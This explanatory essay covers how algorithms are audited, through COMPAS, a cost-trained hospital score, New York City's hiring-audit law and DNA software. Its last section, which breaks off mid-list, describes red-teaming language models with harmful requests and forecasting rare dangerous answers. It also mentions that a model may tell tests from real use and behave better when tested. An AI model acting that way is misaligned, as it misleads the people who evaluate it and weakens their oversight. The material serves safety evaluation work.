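COMPAS is a set of scores that American courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists audited one of the scores by comparing its predictions with defendants' records over the next two years. In 2019 researchers used the same method to audit a score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They learned more than the journalists, mostly because they knew what the developer had trained the score to predict and could compare that with a better measure.

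### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

A COMPAS assessment starts with 137 questions, which staff answer by asking the defendant or looking in criminal records. The software turns some of the answers into a score from 1 to 10 and labels it low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). According to *Machine Bias*, the article announcing the findings of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, Northpointe said the formula includes factors such as education and employment but did not disclose how it combines them.

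ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an audit of scores from Broward County, Florida, which the journalists chose partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched the two sets by name and date of birth. Misspelt names caused some wrong matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the error rate was 3.75%.

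For their criterion they borrowed from the vendor. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new offence within two years, so a "reoffender" was someone with a new arrest in that time, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. The guide also reports that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones, so the journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. They had enough follow-up for 7,214 people, and these are the counts for the two largest groups:

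| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |

The *false positive rate*, the share of non-reoffenders whom the score marked as risky, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate*, the share of reoffenders with a low score, was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for Black defendants. When ProPublica used a stricter cutoff, counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were still unequal, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

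The team published its data and code, and others found a mistake in them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the journalists applied the two-year cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. As a result, about 45% of defendants in the dataset are reoffenders, when the correct figure is nearer 36%. The mistake has little effect on the two error rates, because one is calculated only among reoffenders and the other only among non-reoffenders.

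ProPublica also tested whether race predicted a higher score among otherwise similar defendants. It fitted a regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed, using race, age group, sex, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were 45% more likely than similar white defendants to get a medium or high score. The counts in the table support a claim about frequency, while the regression bears on a causal claim about how the COMPAS formula works. The two claims held up very differently afterwards.

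### How both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that a score is fair if the defendants it marks as risky reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. In ProPublica's own counts, the rates were close, at 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also defended the score, concluding that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

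In a hypothetical example, a score rates two groups of 200 people that differ only in how many reoffend. In each group, it marks 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it marks do reoffend, so it works equally well in both by the vendor's standard.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 100 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Reoffenders the score marks | 60 | 24 |
| Others the score marks | 40 | 16 |
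| Share of marked people who reoffend | 60 of 100 = 60% | 24 of 40 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 16 of 160 = 10% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be marked as one in group B. If the developer lowers group A's false positive rate to 10%, the score marks only 10 of the group's 100 non-reoffenders. To keep 60% of its marks correct, it can then mark only 15 reoffenders, since 15 out of 25 is 60%. It now misses 85% of the reoffenders in group A and 40% of those in group B, so the inequality has moved from false positives to missed reoffenders.

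Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of marked people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, the score marks pN(1 − FNR) reoffenders and, for each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Dividing the number of marked non-reoffenders by the total number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

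In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting the white base rate into the formula for Black defendants, with the other terms unchanged, lowers their false positive rate from 45% to about 27%. This is a rough guide, because a real change in the base rate would shift the other terms too, but it suggests that much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates.

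Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They set out three conditions. In each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend should match that score. The average score of reoffenders should be the same across groups, as should the average score of non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if one of these is approximately true. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are computed, so a judge who estimates risks in her head faces the same limit.

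The two sides had therefore applied different criteria to nearly the same evidence, and nobody had chosen a criterion beforehand. Calculation alone cannot settle which one to use. A judge wants a score of 8 to mean the same for every defendant, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being marked high-risk anyway. Chouldechova points out that the consequences depend on how the score is used. If people marked high-risk get 12 months and everyone else gets 6, non-reoffenders in group A serve 8.4 months on average and those in group B serve 6.6. If people marked high-risk get job training instead, the same error rates favour group A.

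Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests. If the police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, the base rates, error rates and predictive values are all wrong. Canadian researchers whom ProPublica cites raised this possibility about another risk score. Court records cannot show whether this happened, because they omit crimes that the police missed.

### What the audit got wrong about age

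Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, made a different criticism of the regression, arguing that it misrepresented how COMPAS uses age. Northpointe's guide describes the score as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed negative weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this by plotting raw scores, which the software computes before converting them to the 1–10 scale, against age. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history and nothing else to raise their risk. These lowest scores followed a curve rather than the straight line the guide implies, falling by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that.

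ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age brackets, under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45, and treated everyone within a bracket as the same age. But Black defendants in Broward County were younger than white defendants, with a median age at assessment of 27 against 33. On the estimated curve, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than an otherwise identical 33-year-old. Because both fall in the middle bracket, the regression cannot attribute this difference to age, and some of it can appear as an effect of race.

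Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict the rest of the general score, with and without race as an input. Including race improved the predictions only slightly, reducing the typical error of the most accurate of their four methods from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

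They also tested a rule that predicts an arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants, even though the rule uses only age. The COMPAS gaps were larger, but unequal error rates can come from a formula that uses race, one that uses only age, or many others, so auditors cannot identify the formula from outcomes alone.

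Rudin and colleagues go further and call the comparison of error rates invalid too, because it doesn't account for age or criminal history. That seems too strong, since the false positive rates correctly describe who bore the errors, whatever caused them. But those errors don't establish what the formula contains.

Rudin, Wang and Coker's own reconstruction also rests on guesses. They had none of the answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse, and they could not explain most of what remained of the score after removing age. They acknowledge that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. Northpointe responded that the guide's equation was an informal description for practitioners. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they take this as a sign that the company does transform age,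 and they ask how a reader was supposed to know that the equation was informal. They had also counted charges, and learned only from Northpointe that COMPAS counts arrests. A clearer pattern emerged when they switched.

Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking individual scores. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible score for violence. As far as they could tell from the documentation, a long record should make this impossible, so they suspect that someone entered the wrong data. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found a mistake on his form after the parole board denied him parole. He could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he could not prove that the mistake had affected his score.

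How common such mistakes are depends on how many answers the score uses. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about three quarters of forms with 137 entries contain at least one error. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article on predicting recidivism, explains that most of the 137 items describe a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. The violence score uses at most 26 of them, and at the same error rate, about 23% of forms would have at least one error among 26 entries.

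### Replacing the score with a published rule

Rudin proposes using rules that anyone can read instead of auditing secret scores of this kind. The rejoinder gives an example that a learning algorithm produced from data. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The authors do not recommend this rule, but use it to show that a person can see what it does and object to it.

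The argument depends on such rules being as accurate as the alternatives. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies, on data from Broward County and elsewhere, in which short, readable models predicted reoffending as well as complicated machine-learning models. COMPAS itself is only moderately accurate. In ProPublica's analysis, its three risk categories ranked a pair of defendants correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Northpointe's own study reported 68%.

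If the rule had been published, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score with the correct answer. Publishing it would also help judges. COMPAS leaves out the current charge, and a judge who does not know this may assume the score already reflects it. A judge who can see how many points age or past arrests add can decide how much a completed drug treatment programme should offset those points.

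Publishing a model's rule does not make its error rates equal. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a very simple model using age and number of earlier offences is as unequal as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. But when the rule is public, people can argue about whether age should count without first having to establish that it does.

The company that makes COMPAS argues that secrecy pays for development, and that every agency using the tool already has access to its variables and logic. Critics reply that this access goes to the agency, not to the person being scored. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as advisory information in *Loomis*, a case about a defendant's right to challenge the score. It required pre-sentence reports to warn that the company treats the weights as proprietary. The law professor Brandon Garrett has remarked that, with the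 weights secret, the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

A more general reply to Rudin is that predicting arrests is an unusually easy case for simple rules. The useful inputs are a few numbers with plain meanings, such as age and past arrests, and their relation to the outcome is simple, so a complicated model can add little accuracy. Machine learning can do much better where the relation is complex. Nobody has written a short rule that reads X-ray images or answers questions in ordinary prose, since a single pixel or word means very little on its own. Rudin and colleagues make their claim about accuracy for criminal justice, where it is convincing, but it doesn't give an auditor of a large language model a simpler replacement for the model.

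### A hospital score trained on cost

Many American health systems run "care management" programmes, which give extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex needs. They often use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. At the hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme. The software calculated scores from insurance claims and did not use race as an input.

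The researchers could audit the model without looking inside it because they had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, and they knew the developer had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs over the following year. They also had medical records, with diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them a measure of illness separate from cost.

They began by comparing Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse results on measures such as blood pressure and diabetes control. The score was supposed to measure need, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients, on average, to be selected.

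The researchers next compared the same patients by cost and found that Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same. If the vendor had defended its product as Northpointe did, by showing that a given score predicted the same result in both groups, the defence would have been accurate for cost.

The two findings are consistent because equally sick patients did not have the same medical costs. Black patients had about $1,800 less in medical spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. People who have trouble getting to a doctor, or whom doctors treat less, have smaller bills. A model that predicts bills accurately will therefore give them lower scores than their illness justifies.

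To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. This is much stronger causal evidence than ProPublica's regression, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the result change. The test identifies a design choice as the cause, but it does not show which insurance claims lowered a particular patient's score.

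The study's best-known figure, repeated in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* and many other papers, is a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of automatically identified patients who are Black. The share would reach 46.5% if the programme kept replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the gap in illness disappeared. The figure is easily misread as the share of Black patients who would get help. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes the researchers' caution that they had studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre.

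*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this fault *label bias*, the use of a biased stand-in for the quantity a model should predict. COMPAS may have it too, since arrests stand in for crimes. ProPublica could not run the hospital study's test because it had no second measure of offending to compare with arrests.

### What has happened since

Both tools stayed in use after their audits. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert report in *Code is law* (2024) that judges in several states, including New York, Wisconsin and Florida, still receive COMPAS predictions. In 2020 Rudin, Wang and Coker reported that the company that sells COMPAS was trying to patent its model, which would let it make the model public and still keep competitors from copying it. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the company also planned to replace a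 separate COMPAS scale for pretrial release in California with one it was testing on data from a Californian jurisdiction.

The manufacturer of the hospital score repeated the auditors' analysis on its own national data, found the same disparity, and worked with them on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this gap by about 84%. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how medical societies have been removing race from clinical formulas, but that would not have helped here because the hospital score never included race.

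Audits from outcomes have continued since the two disputes. Researchers still use the Broward data, for example in *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which reported evidence that COMPAS has a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants. Engel and colleagues used the data to argue that COMPAS predictions favour jail over release, whoever the defendant is. New York City now requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited by comparing results across groups. In hospitals, the bias checklist covers whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, but *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found in 2024 that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models already in use.

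### Verdict on the two audits

The audits' conclusions differ most on cause. ProPublica lacked the COMPAS formula and some of the inputs, and it had only one measure of the outcome. The hospital researchers had data on what the score was trained to predict and a second measure to test it against.

| Kind of claim | COMPAS | Hospital score |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Not examined; the vendor's development records and the jail's data entry were out of reach | Not examined, apart from the choice of training target |
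| Behaviour | Established which scores defendants received; open whether the software calculated them from correct answers, because the questionnaires and formula were missing | Established which scores patients received |
| Frequency | Established for Broward County in 2013 and 2014, if an arrest counts as reoffending | Established for one hospital, and the manufacturer found the same pattern in national data |
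| Cause | Open, because of secrecy; race, age and unseen answers could each explain part of the gap | Established for the training target; open for any single patient's score |
| Absence | "Errors fall equally on both races" is refuted; "race has no influence on the score" is undecided | "Equally sick patients get equal scores" is refuted for the original version; the corrected one still had a small gap |

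## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software audited every year and to publish the results. The audits of COMPAS and the hospital score, by contrast, happened because journalists and researchers obtained data and chose to study it. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, calls the New York law the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in 2021, and after two delays the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

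### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, sorts, ranks or recommends candidates for a job or a promotion. Under the city's rules, a computer must have worked out at least part of the formula, so the law doesn't cover a points system that a manager wrote by hand. The employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that weighs the score equally with an interview therefore needs no audit, but would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight.

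The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer still hires the auditor, so Birhane and colleagues would class the auditor as internal.

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of real candidates the tool has assessed. They may pool records from several employers, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from.

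Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it will start using the tool. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

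### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a hotel chain's software picks 200 of 400 applicants for interview:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 |
| Black women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
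| White men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 |

The software selects half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black applicants and half of all white applicants, so every impact ratio for sex alone or race alone is 1.00. The gap in selection rates appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the rules require.

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. The hotel chain complies by publishing its ratio of 0.67, and it would also comply with a ratio of 0.10, although other laws against discrimination still apply. One of the city's sample audits, for an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

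For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. This can hide a large gap. If two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 from each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from the first group, the second group's selection rate is a quarter of the first's. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object to the median because employers set their own cutoffs.

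### What the calculation leaves out

The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Software that tossed a coin for each applicant would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. Gerchick and colleagues found something similar in some real audits, where the "test data" were invented applicants with scores from a random-number generator, so the audits measured the generator rather than the tool.

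The audits don't measure how often a tool wrongly accepts or rejects people. ProPublica could compare false positive rates for COMPAS because it knew which defendants had been arrested again. A bias audit doesn't follow up the people a hiring tool accepted, and no one knows how the people it rejected would have done in the job. The audits also have to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50, or every applicant with a disability, could have perfect impact ratios.

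A ratio also doesn't show why a gap exists. If the ratio for women is 0.7, the software may have learned to mark down career breaks, or the advertisement may have drawn fewer qualified women. The hospital researchers could test their explanation by training new models, but Local Law 144 gives auditors no right to the access they would need to do the same. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, notes that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

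Even the ratios that auditors do report can be very uncertain, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of the audits they studied, and calculated how far the missing people could move each result. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* more applicants have no recorded group, the true selection rate lies between

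s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Another sample audit in the city's rules has 41 Native American applicants, of whom the tool selected 18. The ratio of their selection rate to that of the most selected group is 0.85. The audit leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Native American, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 6% (18 of 291) to 92% (268 of 291), depending on how many of the 250 the tool selected, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78.

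If the missing applicants all came from one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would, spending at most 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, they had found 14 reports and 12 notices.

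These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might be hiding an audit. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 companies that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, which may cost more than the city's fines. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covers and then declined to post them. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports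 were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues note that selective publication would produce this pattern, though their data cannot prove that it did.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and collected 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted low ratios, finding 9 in 386, whereas the 53% counts audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations), and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%. If each ratio independently had a 9-in-386 chance of being low, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent, and the samples differ, so this calculation only shows that most ratios can be 0.8 or higher while many audits contain a lower one.

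The reports also leave out information readers need. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. In 62%, they couldn't find which job the tool was for. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a change in the ratios from 2023 to 2024 came from a change in the software. Some employers or auditors overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

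### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* dates the review to July 2023 through June 2025. The clearest finding concerns 32 companies among which the department had found one case of non-compliance and the state's auditors found at least 17 potential ones, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. These may not all be violations, because the definition gives employers so much room to argue that they are not covered.

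The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports, and criticised how the department handled complaints. Relying on complaints is a weak way to enforce this law because people can't complain about a tool they don't know about, and applicants are often unaware that AI tools are screening them, according to the Comptroller's own summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits, reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

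Developments in 2026 have increased the pressure on the department more than they have added to employers' duties. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated decision tools affect employees. In August, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still named the Comptroller's review as the notable development under Local Law 144. State legislators have proposed bills that would close the gap in scope and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law*.

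### Audits of DNA software

Audits in forensic science show that neither a stricter formula nor a broader standard would by itself fix these problems. Probabilistic genotyping software compares DNA from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people, with a suspect's profile. It outputs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. American laboratories must test the software themselves before using it in criminal cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what these tests should cover.

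Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat the tests as audits. They turned each "shall" in the standard into a requirement, gave unclear wording its most lenient reading, and checked five laboratory reports on one program, STRmix. All five could count as compliant, but they fell short of the purposes stated or implied in the standard and its factsheet.

Part of the problem was what the audit covered. An analyst must enter the number of people who contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can change the software's result. In one laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. The standard requires laboratories to evaluate the analyst's inputs and to address accuracy, but not to measure how the inputs affect accuracy.

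The standard also does not require a definition of acceptable performance. One report found that as many as 1.3% of results were false positives in some tests and as many as 16% were false negatives, and called this performance "expected" without having stated any expectations beforehand. Another called its false positives "not a failure" of the software. None of the five reports used its errors to specify kinds of DNA sample for which analysts should not use the program. This matters in court because some federal judges have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested. Another court counted compliance with published standards, including this body's, in favour of admitting the evidence.

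Five reports are a small sample, since 91 American laboratories use STRmix and few have published their tests. The lenient reading is based only on what the wording permits, and an accreditor might apply the standard differently. New York's Local Law 144 prescribes an exact calculation for a narrow question, while ASB 018 covers much more but relies on vague verbs such as "address" and "consider". Neither sets a passing mark or requires the auditor to set one, so an auditor can satisfy either without deciding whether the system is good enough.

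### Audit washing and the value of a public number

Critics call it *audit washing* when an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor claiming that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", and a dashboard that marked every result green on the basis of test data alone. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power criticised audits more generally as "rituals of verification". Auditors find it easier to check procedures and paperwork than the quality of the work, so organisations build procedures that auditors can check. The report then reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved.

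Power's account fits the DNA audits well. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and Jin and colleagues ask whether the standard was meant to improve practice or to legitimise what laboratories already did.

Even a narrow audit under Local Law 144 puts selection rates on a public website, where people with no connection to the employer can use them. Gerchick and colleagues could find low ratios, recalculate results for missing applicants and expose random test data only because the law had forced some employers to publish their audits. They have released their dataset. Before the law, an outsider would usually have needed a leak or a lawsuit to see such figures.

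The reply is convincing for the audits that employers publish, but it doesn't address the ones they withhold. It also holds only if readers can connect the number to a specific tool, its version and the employer's actual use of it, which pooled data often prevent. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the regulator before using the tool, and that the regulator keep every audit on a public page. Registration would make it harder to hide or overwrite a bad result, although an employer could still claim that the law did not cover its tool.

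### Verdict on the hiring and DNA audits

| Kind of claim | Hiring tools | DNA software |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Established that some employers published audits; open for the rest, because they decide whether the law covers them and need not show why | Established that four laboratories ran tests; partly open who ran them, since some reports suggest the developer did |
| Behaviour | Established for applicants in the historical data, if the records are accurate; random test data establish nothing about the tool | Established for the samples tested, with the inputs the laboratories chose |
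| Frequency | Established for some pooled groups of applicants; open for most single employers, because of pooling and missing demographic data | Error rates established on test samples; open for casework, because the tests did not fully include analysts' mistakes |
| Cause | Not examined | One laboratory linked some false negatives to undercounted contributors; otherwise largely open |
| Absence | "The tool is free of bias" is unsupported even when every ratio is above 0.8 | "The software never implicates the wrong person" is refuted by the false positives in the laboratories' own tests |

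## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The DNA laboratories could report error rates because their software made mistakes during the tests. Developers who test a language model for dangerous answers often have no mistakes to count. They send it several hundred requests for something harmful, such as instructions for making a poison, and it refuses them all. Then they release it to millions of people, some of whom may get an answer. Simple statistics can turn a clean test into a claim about how often the model fails, but the claim is weak. In 2025 researchers tried to do better by forecasting failures they had not yet seen.

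### The rule of three

The calculation for the auditor's clean sample of 59 loan applications works for any number of trials. If each use of a model has the same unknown probability p of ending in failure, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who gets a clean result can reject every value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The largest value she can't reject is the 95% upper bound:

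(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, but a test with no failures can't show that.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at 100 million uses |
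|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 1 in a million takes 2,995,731 trials with no failures. To bring the upper bound on expected failures down to one a day, the auditor needs a test with no failures that is about three times as large as the day's use.

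Public test sets are much smaller than this. *Red-teaming* means trying to provoke a model into harmful output, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts for it. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that passes them all could still fail on 1 prompt in 701. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. The paper recommends that laboratories publish the upper bound on the failure rate with every clean result, which would cost them nothing.

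### Four ways to spoil the bound

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If a tester writes 30 questions, has a program rephrase each one 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. Failures do cluster by question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports 40,800 answers from 34 models, but to only 200 questions. When the models had no reference material, the rate of high-risk errors on the 15 worst questions ranged from 52.9% to 97.1%. A test that omitted those 15 would have made the models look much safer, however often it repeated the others.

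The test inputs must also resemble real ones. Suppose all 3,000 test prompts are in English, a tenth of real prompts are in other languages, and the model fails on one in 20 of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 200, five times the bound, and a longer test in English would not reveal it. In the clinical study, the average rate of high-risk errors was 12.0% without reference material and 2.6% with clean, relevant documents supplied by the researchers. No hospital could count on having such documents, so a vendor who tested only with them would understate the risk more than fourfold. The condition also fails if the model can distinguish a test from real use and behaves better in the test.

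The bound holds only if the system stays the same, and a repair changes it. Suppose the 2,000th trial exposes a failure, the developer retrains the model, and the next 1,000 trials are clean. Only those 1,000 trials count, so the bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 330. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warned that a bad repair can make ordinary software worse by any amount, and that a long run without a failure seems to be the only way to rule this out.

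Finally, the grader, which in a large test is usually another program, must recognise a failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to 1 in 500. If it can't recognise some kind of failure, such as a plausible prescription with a fatal dose, the test gives no bound on that kind. The measured rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its replies, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%, so counting gibberish as a failure changes GPT-OSS's rate much more than Gemma's.

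### How to forecast a failure nobody has seen

Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to address this gap by getting more information from each prompt, or *query*. A model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may refuse the same request for dangerous instructions 999 times and answer it once. The paper defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour being tested for. An ordinary test records only whether a reply showed the behaviour, so it treats a refused query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 the same as one with a probability of 1 in a billion, although the first is a million times more likely to fail.

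The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the company's Claude models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, a version of Claude tuned to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit the answer. The forecast then had three steps.

1. *Estimate each query's elicitation probability.* The cheap way uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Multiplying them along a particular harmful sentence gives the chance of that sentence, even if the model never produces it. A more realistic but more expensive way is to sample many replies and count those that contain a telling word, such as the name of a key ingredient.

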